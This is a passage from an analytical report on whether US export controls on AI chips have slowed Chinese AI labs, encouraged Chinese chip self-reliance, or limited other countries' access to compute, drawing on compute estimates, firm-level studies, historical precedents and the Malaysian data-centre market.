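The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak exploit scores. This hypothesis is plausible because American companies try to stop their public models from writing exploits, so a lab that trained on those models' answers would see few good examples.

The July results were soon out of date. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, had found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and wants tighter controls. But Zhipu's own figures, in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, also show a big improvement. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on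 ExploitBench, against 78 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu ran three versions of each task and combined everything the model achieved across them. Comparing the 54.4 directly with Kimi K3's 32 is therefore risky unless the two institutes counted in the same way.

### DeepSeek as evidence for both sides

The argument about compute and Chinese models became famous because of an estimate that training DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, cost about $5.6 million. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. The estimate assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

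The chip-hours are believable. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that many in 2.8 million chip-hours, each H800 had to average about 330 trillion a second, only a sixth of its peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

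But the $5.6 million covered only the final training run. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. If DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, as Amodei's sources reported, training V3 used 4 per cent of them for two months. At the same $2 an hour per chip, running all 50,000 for a year would cost about $876 million.

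Critics of the controls argued that DeepSeek had matched much richer rivals with chips Washington had meant to be second-rate. Its engineers had worked around the H800's slow links to other chips, in part by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication. Supporters answered that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

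DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which the 2022 export rules still allowed. The model is therefore evidence against the effectiveness of those rules, but poor evidence about the stricter 2023 rules. DeepSeek's success with 2,048 chips also doesn't show what it would have done with 20,000.

### What later Chinese models ran on

Later Chinese models kept relying on American hardware, as far as companies and officials have disclosed. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Moonshot also used H800s to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025. A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia chips that it could not legally have bought. Zhipu trained an image model entirely on Huawei's chips, but the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train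 it on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

The compute used to train Chinese models also stayed surprisingly low. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about as much as R1 had ten months earlier. GPT-5 took perhaps 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 150 on the index, against 145 for the Chinese model. xAI's Grok 4 took perhaps 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only 147, which suggests that some American labs use their chips inefficiently. The compute estimates for the American models are speculative.

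### What Chinese labs say about shortages

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American AI might be widening. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the same Beijing conference that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to new research. He thought a Chinese company had at most a one in five chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years.

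Companies' actions are better evidence than their leaders' complaints, which may bring them subsidies or a larger allocation of chips. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers who used its models over the internet, because it was short of servers, and it later offered discounts for use at night. In January 2026 Zhipu limited daily sales of its coding subscription. But American companies also ration use, even though export controls don't stop them from buying chips. Anthropic, for example, introduced weekly limits for its heaviest users in 2025.

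Spending is more useful for telling a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than it had planned, because of the supply of AI chips. A company with money it can't spend on chips is short of chips. For the smaller labs, money may well be the tighter limit. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026)

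 essay on labs with little compute, the group estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, put together. Part of that difference reflects what investors were willing to pay. The Next Web gives private AI investment as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though private investment leaves out state money.

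### Whether the shortage causes the gap

The gap between Chinese and American models was wide before the strict rules existed. According to The Next Web, Chinese models trailed by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, when Nvidia could still legally sell the H800 in China. Since then, Washington has mostly tightened the controls and the gap has mostly narrowed. The controls might still have worked, because the gap could have narrowed faster without them, but the timing is not evidence that they did.

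A small gap in months is also compatible with a large effect of compute. Suppose that better methods make every chip four times as productive each year, which was Amodei's guess, and that labs in both countries triple their stock of chips. Their effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A Chinese lab that always has a tenth as much as its American rival will be behind by the time it takes effective compute to grow tenfold:

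log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months

If distillation lets the Chinese lab do the same work with a third of the compute, the lag falls to about six months. These inputs are rough, but they help explain why American companies can have "such a commanding resource lead" and still not pull away, which Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes as puzzling. When the field moves this fast, even a tenfold lead in compute may put a company less than a year ahead.

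Epoch AI doubts that clever research alone can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Scarcity pushes labs to find efficient methods, but labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a lab with more chips can test more ideas. American labs also pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Open publication helps labs that are behind, but American labs can also read DeepSeek's papers.

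Distillation is different because it mainly helps the follower. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the compute a lab needs several times over, though probably not tenfold. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. But distilled models can be weaker than the original. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. A lab still has to do its own trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

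On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason for the narrower gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese models are weaker evidence of how little compute a lab needs, because American companies had already paid for part of the work.

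Rented and smuggled chips also make the effect of the controls harder to judge. If a Chinese lab trains a good model on American chips in Malaysia, critics may say that the controls didn't stop it, and supporters may say that it needed American chips. Neither point shows whether the controls held the lab back, because a lab that has to rent abroad may pay more, wait longer or get fewer chips than it wants and still produce a good model. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many chips the lab would have bought in an open market, and the labs don't publish that.

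### Training one model and serving millions

A shortage of computing power may hurt more once a model has users. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes. DeepSeek could therefore generate about 44 trillion tokens with the same number of operations it used to train V3. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would reach that total in 44 days, and the demand would continue after that. Serving them would require more chips than this count of operations suggests, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory.

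AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens. The two institutes allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt on the simulated network, enough for 10,000 of those imaginary users for a day.

A country can therefore have an excellent model and too few chips to let everyone use it. Benchmarks would not show this shortage, since a tester needs only enough compute to run the questions once or a few times. Serving also competes with research for the same chips, as Lin complained, so heavy use of one model can mean fewer experiments for the next. But Huawei's chips can take over some of the serving, and open weights reduce the load further, because a company in Europe that runs Kimi K3 supplies its own hardware.

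### Forecasts for 2027

In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of making more Chinese chips quickly. It saw a further risk for China if American labs use their extra compute to run AI researchers, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in chips stayed the same. Tang Jie was more optimistic by June. In Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*

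, he is reported as telling Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's best model before the end of the year.

The newest forecast is worse for China. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be only slightly above the average gap Epoch AI has found since 2023, and well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible in 2028 under tighter rules.

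Even if the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to say why. The deadline for licences on rented compute falls in February, while American companies are also trying to cut off distillation. A Chinese lab that loses its chips in Malaysia and its access to Claude within a few months will probably fall behind, and supporters of either policy could claim the credit. Researchers could learn more by comparing labs that relied mostly on rented chips with labs that had their own, if the companies disclosed which they used.

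## Whether the controls have sped up Chinese self-reliance

Chinese labs that lose their rented chips in February 2027 will need other computing power, and some already plan to use more Chinese hardware. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*, a Chinese brokerage reported that the remote access rule would make leading language model developers adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster. At the end of November, shares in several Chinese chip suppliers rose 20 per cent in a day, the most the exchange allows.

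Critics of the controls see a pattern of restrictions speeding up Chinese self-reliance. CSIS has published arguments for the controls, but its *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more ambitious Chinese push for domestic chips. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a stronger claim from the analyst Dan Wang, who thinks American restrictions have "on net" accelerated Chinese innovation.

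The controls backfired only if they raised Chinese investment and innovation above what would have happened anyway, and if the extra progress outweighs the harm. Suppose Chinese chip firms would have spent 100 billion yuan on research without the controls and now spend 130 billion, but each yuan achieves 30 per cent less because they cannot buy the best equipment. Their research would then achieve only as much as 91 billion yuan would have without the controls, so the controls would have slowed China down despite raising spending.

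A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can buy Huawei's, find ways to do the same work with fewer chips, or publish its models so that outsiders help improve them. Only the first option directly reduces China's need for foreign hardware. DeepSeek's efficient methods, for example, ran on Nvidia's chips.

Some of the apparent substitution is only a change of foreign supplier. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that American chip exports fell after the controls, while exports of chip-making equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. A Chinese factory that replaces an American machine with a Japanese one still depends on foreign suppliers, although it can use the machine to make Chinese chips.

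### Evidence from the 2007 rule on military goods

The best evidence that export controls can stimulate Chinese innovation comes from a much older rule. In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain exports to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. The draft rule had covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after public comments. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported goods in any of the 59 remaining categories with firms that had imported goods only in the 18 dropped ones.

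Affected firms' imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their total imports of those products fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. Over the following years, the firms' research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. They also patented more in fields unrelated to the controlled goods, which suggests they did more than copy the missing parts. Their sales fell by only 3.4 per cent, so the harm looks fairly small.

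Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese suppliers that could make the controlled products. These suppliers' patent applications in related technologies rose by 361 per cent, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, which implies a rise from about one application a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. The researchers had no records of who supplied whom before 2014, so they assumed that the 2014 relationships existed in 2007. But some firms may have become suppliers after 2007 because they had already developed a good product.

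The main results have weaknesses too. When the researchers matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, patents still rose, but the effect on research spending was no longer statistically significant. BIS chose which 18 products to drop by considering how useful each product was to the military and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so the products it kept were probably the more strategic ones. The Chinese government had begun a 15-year programme for "indigenous innovation" in 2006, and might have supported those technologies anyway. However, private firms accounted for most of the increase, and it remained when the researchers allowed for state ownership.

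*How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents this research as a warning to today's policymakers. The warning is reasonable, but the 2007 rule covered only the military uses of a few dozen kinds of product. A firm that lost access to one American component could still buy most of its other equipment abroad, whereas a Chinese chipmaker now has trouble buying the chips, the memory and the machines that make both. The paper leaves open whether the benefits of export controls outweigh the harm of stimulating a rival.

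### Companies on the Entity List

Most other studies follow companies that BIS put on the Entity List, and their results conflict. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, and finds that being listed raised both research spending and patent applications. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* also finds that research increased, but that its output rose little or not at all.

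Other studies give less support to the claim that the controls have backfired. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that listed companies patented less. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, by Hayakawa and Yang (2025), found no clear change in research spending. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found large financial losses at Chinese companies.

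| Study | Listed firms and comparison group | Change after listing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Chinese firms on the list, compared with firms not on it | Research spending relative to firm size: +16.58% in the next year | Does not correct for how Washington chose the firms |
| Cao and colleagues | Up to 182 firms, compared with others in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patents: −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality | Covers listings up to 2019, before the chip rules |
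| Hayakawa and Yang | Firms on Chinese stock exchanges, 2015 to 2022, compared with similar firms | Research spending: no significant change; assets: −6%; subsidies: +23% | Follows firms for only a year after listing |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 firms, compared with others in the same industries | Revenue: −58%; employees: −33%; assets: −36% | Leaves out firms that closed or stopped reporting |

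Part of the disagreement comes from measuring research spending as a share of assets. If a company with assets of 100 million yuan spends 5 million on research, the ratio is 5 per cent. If its assets fall to 94 million, the ratio rises to 5.3 per cent even though its research spending hasn't changed. Hayakawa and Yang think this may explain some of the earlier positive results, but their own finding on assets was not statistically significant under a second method, so the explanation is uncertain.

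Hayakawa and Yang found the clearest increase among companies for which BIS presumes it will deny export licenses, while companies under case-by-case review stockpiled goods instead. Subsidies complicate the results further, because government money can keep a listed company's laboratories open. If officials take that money from another promising company, the study will show a benefit to the listed company even though China as a whole may gain nothing.

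In the World Bank study, the fall in patents came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, while companies without such partners filed more. Patents also rose slightly in fields that supply knowledge to the restricted fields and fell in fields that draw on them. This fits the 2007 evidence on suppliers, since a company that makes a substitute for an American product can gain while its customers suffer.

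Chinese researchers may also learn less from foreign companies. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, relative to other fields. The loss of knowledge is probably smaller than that, because Chinese engineers can still read patents filed in the United States.

Albertson and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that listing harmed Chinese companies, which anyone claiming the controls backfired has to weigh. The fall in listed companies' revenue grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent after five, though the later figure covers only companies listed before 2020. They found no significant effect on solvency, but this is weak evidence that listed companies survive, because a company needed at least three years of accounts after its listing to enter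 the sample. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list had enough data.

American tariffs rose in the same years, and their effect on innovation is unclear. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms more exposed to the tariffs filed fewer patents. *The Effect of the U.S.–China Trade War on Chinese Corporate Innovation* (Li, Liu and Yuan, 2025) found that tariffs were associated with more research spending. A study of the Entity List can therefore overstate or understate the effect of export controls by including the effect of tariffs.

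None of these studies can settle whether the October 2022 chip rules backfired, because they all compare some Chinese firms with others, and the rules apply to the whole country. Even a Chinese cloud company that has never been on the Entity List cannot serve as an unaffected comparison, since it cannot freely buy an H100 and may invest in Chinese chips for fear of the next rule.

### What Jin and colleagues found on GitHub

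Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for efficiency and openness rather than substitution. Much of their evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Developers can "fork" a project's repository, which holds its files, to make their own copy and change it without affecting the original. Some people fork a project to build on it and others just to try it or keep a copy, so forks measure interest better than they measure use.

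The researchers counted forks of language-model repositories in the weeks around four American events. Three were changes to the export controls, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The other was the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised chip factories in the United States. Compared with the week before each event, forks by developers they associated with China rose by an average of 0.143 per repository per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven repositories. The increase for developers associated with the United States was 0.012. The difference was largest around the export controls.

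But the researchers guessed each developer's location from the time of day, assigning every fork up to hour 17 to China and every later one to the United States. If the hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's public records normally are, the "Chinese" forks include those made during the whole working day in India and Europe, and during the morning in New York. The figures are also absolute increases, so a group that starts with ten times as many forks will gain ten times as many from the same percentage rise.

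Other events in those weeks could also explain the rise in interest. China has a national holiday from 1 to 7 October, so the week before the 2022 rule was probably quiet for Chinese developers, and forks would have risen when they went back to work. DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's rule, and many people would have copied its code even without the rule. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model repositories with other kinds, which should remove most of the holiday effect but not the effect of news about language models. They describe the rise in interest around the time of the controls as an association, and their results do not show that the controls caused it.

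Their evidence on efficiency comes from research papers. They searched titles and abstracts for six topics, such as compressing models or running them on phones, and found that Chinese output on these topics grew relative to American output after the 2022 controls. One would expect this if Chinese researchers were short of chips. But the measure subtracts the number of American papers from the number of Chinese ones, and Chinese researchers were publishing more about AI in general. If Chinese researchers doubled their output on every topic, the measure could show a shift towards efficiency even though the share of their work on efficiency had stayed the same.

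Openness also has other explanations. A company that is behind can win users by giving its models away, and Meta published the weights of its Llama models without pressure from export controls. China's government had encouraged open and collaborative innovation since 2015, and its 2021 five-year plan made open-source software part of national strategy. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that both governments favoured open-source AI before the chip controls. They argue more convincingly that openness became more valuable to Chinese companies when foreign technology became less reliable, since the US government cannot cut off access to a model that a company has already downloaded.

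### Chinese industrial policy before 2022

Self-reliance in chips was Chinese policy long before the controls. In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion. The 2015 plan Made in China 2025 set targets for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 per cent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. Some of the investment that critics attribute to the controls would therefore have happened without them.

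But plans and money did not make customers willing to buy from Chinese chipmakers while they could still order from Nvidia. The controls gave Huawei something like the protection of a high tariff, while hurting its Chinese customers. Such protection can help a domestic industry develop. Liu and colleagues cite research by the economist Réka Juhász on the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade cut France off from British trade and French firms took up mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects.

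Protection does not make every product easy to copy. China still lacks its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that can mass-produce chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate the light but had not made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for producing one. Foreign Policy In Focus puts China's self-sufficiency in chip-making equipment at 13.6 per cent in 2024, against a target of about 50 per cent for 2025.

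### How the baseline changes the answer

Whether Huawei's research spending suggests a strong response to the controls depends on the comparison. The company spent 59.6 billion yuan in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022, according to figures in Hayakawa and Yang. Spending rose by 59 per cent in the four years after 2018, the last full year before BIS listed the company, but it had risen by 70 per cent in the three years before that.

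But Huawei's research budget had been growing by about 19.4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. At the same rate it would have reached, by 2022,

101.5 × 1.194⁴ ≈ 206 billion yuan

Huawei spent 22 per cent less than it would have if its earlier growth trend had continued. That baseline is probably too high, because a company can hardly keep up such growth for ever. Using the 2018 level instead would set the baseline too low, since it would mean assuming that a fast-growing company would have stopped growing.

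The Big Fund's growth is also hard to attribute to the controls. Its third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, 140 billion more than the second. If the third round had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion, so the controls could explain only 44 billion of the total. The rounds also came five years apart, which suggests a regular schedule more than a reaction to any particular rule. But the second round came a few months after the US put Huawei on the Entity List, so the trend may include a response to earlier American restrictions.

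People also disagree about what to compare China's progress with. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, played down the chip in an advanced Huawei phone and said Chinese technology was "years behind" America's. She was comparing the chip with the best in the world. Critics who saw the same phone as evidence that the controls had failed were comparing it with what China could make before. Both can be right, but neither comparison shows what Huawei would have made if it could still have ordered its chips from TSMC.

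A fair baseline would be the Chinese chip industry without the controls but with the same subsidies, engineers and demand for AI. That industry can't be observed, but in it SMIC would probably have better machines and Huawei would have fewer captive customers. The controls seem to have increased demand for Chinese chips while making them harder to produce, and the balance could change if Chinese toolmakers catch up. The evidence partly supports the claim that the controls backfired, since some Chinese companies, mostly suppliers of restricted goods, have gained from them. It does not yet show that these gains exceed the damage to the rest of the industry.

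### The Cold War and satellite precedents

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for policy on China, finds the controls' effect hard to separate from everything else that held back Soviet technology. One historian concluded that the controls were "probably" an important constraint on the Soviet military. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of them estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Soviet agents stole and smuggled a great deal of Western technology.

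The Soviet Union's bigger problem was that its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Its failure to catch up therefore does not show that the controls worked, and it is a poor guide to China, whose companies compete for customers and have been good at improving on foreign products.

The satellite controls came closer to backfiring. American officials accused two US satellite makers of giving China useful information about its rockets while helping to investigate failed launches. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons from March 1999. Companies then needed US government permission to send a satellite with controlled American parts to China for launch. The European company now called Thales Alenia Space designed satellites that it sold as free of such parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one for a Chinese operator in 2007.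 American manufacturers complained for years about lost sales. The US government returned most commercial satellites to ordinary export controls in 2014 but kept the ban on sending them to China.

Even those satellites were less independent than their maker believed. It emerged in 2013 that some contained controlled American electronics, which the supplier had misclassified. Huawei's AI chips have similarly depended on foreign dies and memory.

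European companies were already building good satellites in 1999 and only had to replace some components. AI chips have no ready alternative, because the foreign direct product rule also covers the most powerful chips from Taiwan and South Korea. A rival free of American technology would have to come mostly from China, and its makers would have to replace the machines as well as the parts. They would also have to keep up with rapid improvement, since a chip that matches Nvidia's product of four years ago is worth much less than a satellite of the same age. But satellite makers competed for perhaps a couple of dozen large commercial orders a year, while Chinese AI companies buy chips by the hundred thousand, so Huawei can pay for many rounds of improvement without selling any chips abroad.

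## Whether the controls keep AI from other countries

Huawei can spare few AI chips for export, so countries other than China mostly have to buy or rent American ones for AI computing power. Most have very little. Critics who call the controls colonial blame the US government for part of this. But a shortage of chips in Kenya could also come from a lack of money, electricity or customers, and US rules for Kenya have been very different from those for China or Malaysia.

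### Where the chips are

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map the GPUs of public cloud companies, which rent computers to anyone who pays. A census from Oxford counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of them had AI chips, in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had the equipment to train models, and the other nine could presumably only run them. Deloitte quotes an Oxford count of 34 countries, most of which rely on foreign-controlled cloud companies or chips. Roughly 160 countries therefore have no AI chips in a public cloud, though these counts leave out universities, ministries and private companies, where some of those countries will have a few.

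The United States is far ahead in AI data centre capacity, measured by electrical power. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies 13.8 gigawatts of capacity worldwide in 2024, 67 per cent of it American. Under announced plans, the total would reach 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 73 per cent in the United States and 93 per cent in the ten largest national markets, including the United States. Capacity outside the United States would still nearly triple, from 4.6 to 13.2 gigawatts, so other countries would have much more computing power despite their smaller share.

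These figures probably leave out much of the capacity in China, which has only 2.5 gigawatts in the 2030 projection. Zakaria estimated for ChinaTalk that 1.8 million H100-equivalents were inside China at the end of 2025. At about 1,120 watts each, they would already draw 2 gigawatts.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States had about 70 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset at the start of 2019, and China about 20 per cent. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent and China about 15. All other countries together had roughly a tenth both times. The data are thin, especially for China, and these other countries might have gained ground without the controls. But their share was already that small more than three years before the first chip rule, so the controls can't have created the basic inequality.

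A country's share of the chips is also a poor measure of who can use them. A company in Chile can rent a GPU in Virginia if it can pay and the US government allows it.

### Money, electricity and customers

For most of the time since 2022, US rules did not restrict chip sales to most poorer countries. A Kenyan or Peruvian company could buy H100s without a licence if it had no Chinese parent.

Few such companies did. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports that until recently Amazon and Microsoft had no cloud sites on the continent outside South Africa, so African companies and researchers relied on data centres in Europe or the United States. It calls reliable electricity a major bottleneck that often determines where the big cloud companies build. ORF Middle East (2026) puts the cost of a hyperscale data centre, the kind that large cloud companies use, at between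 hundreds of millions of dollars and more than a billion. Such a site draws over 10 megawatts around the clock, and some draw over 200, as much as a medium-sized city.

A data centre also needs customers. If its chips sit idle half the time, each hour of useful work costs twice as much, so a small market may be cheaper to serve from abroad even where the power supply is good. Export paperwork could raise costs further for small buyers, since checking a buyer of 50 chips may take a supplier nearly as long as checking a buyer of 5,000. But most of these countries already lacked the money and electricity for data centres, so the paperwork would add only a small burden.

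### What the Diffusion Rule would have done

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have brought nearly every country under the licensing system. It sorted them into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Germany | An exception from the licence requirement |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Malaysia and Poland | Presumption of approval up to a national allocation, then a policy of denial |
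| Bottom | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, as well as Macau | Presumption of denial for any quantity |

The White House said a middle-tier country's allocation was equivalent to about 50,000 advanced GPUs. If these were H100s drawing 1,120 watts each, they would need 56 megawatts. The allocation would be plenty for a country with no AI data centres, but not for one that hoped to become a regional hub.

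The rule exempted small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost $51 million, more than most universities could spend on computers. The rule would therefore hardly have affected an ordinary research laboratory in the middle tier.

Large companies could get around the national allocations by becoming "validated end users", which BIS approves in advance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a company from the United States or certain allied countries could apply for a universal version, which allowed it to build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation. A company from the middle tier could apply only for a national version, which covered specified locations. Microsoft could thus have built in Malaysia and Brazil on one approval, while a Malaysian rival would have had to name each location.

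Partner countries and the chip industry protested. The top tier included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so a laboratory in Warsaw would have faced limits that one in Berlin would not, although both are in the single market. The European Commission objected publicly. BIS dropped the rule two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. It is unclear how much the partners' complaints influenced the decision, because a new administration had taken office by then and Nvidia had also lobbied hard.

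The Diffusion Rule never applied, so no country reached its allocation and BIS refused nobody under it. The rule is therefore no evidence that the controls kept any chips from India or Poland. Some companies may have delayed projects while waiting to see what would happen, but four months is too short for such delays to be visible in investment figures.

The rule is evidence of how American officials ranked other countries, and it helps to show which ones a worldwide cap would have hurt. Most of the roughly 160 countries without AI chips in a public cloud would have had a larger allocation than they could use, while Malaysia, India and the Gulf states might have used up theirs.

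### Licences for five countries

The licence requirement that took effect in November 2026 covers buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that have no American headquarters or parent. For small buyers, it could be stricter than the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed several of the old rule's licence exceptions, and the one for small orders appears to be among them. A Brazilian university that could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a licence under the old rule may now need a licence to buy any.

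Malaysia has the most to lose. It approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data-centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) reports an estimate from industry sources that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia limits its cloud partners to doing at most 49 per cent of their business with Chinese customers, so some operators were probably close to the limit.

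Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres were on hold and could stay that way for up to six months. They spoke three days before BIS filed the rule, expecting new controls but not knowing the details. Investors were also worried about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for diversion. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is one of Nvidia's partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed. The frozen loans therefore reflect uncertainty about the rule and worry about Megaspeed as well as the expected cost of licences.

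Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project who thought up to half of the future capacity that operators in South-East Asia had signed up for "may not happen". But the manager also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance to lock in the price, because the possible profit could exceed the penalty for not using it. Malaysia's 117 approved projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the capacity in use, and some of that demand was always unlikely to appear.

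Investment had also slowed before November. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud projects in the first half of 2026, an average of 47.9 billion a quarter. The nine-month total was 123.5 billion, so approvals in the third quarter were 27.7 billion. Approvals are large and irregular, so one weak quarter doesn't prove much, but comparing 2027 with early 2026 will probably overstate the effect of the rule.

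### How Malaysia and Brazil have responded

Two days after BIS filed the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with it (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). His ministry also had operators warned not to serve Megaspeed and the six related companies on the Entity List. On 1 December he asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, because his officials lacked the records to enforce the rules (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)).

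Malaysia caused part of that problem itself. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country, but it requires no licence for chips that enter, and data centres don't have to reveal who their users are. But Singapore's authorities have also complained about a lack of help, saying in November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

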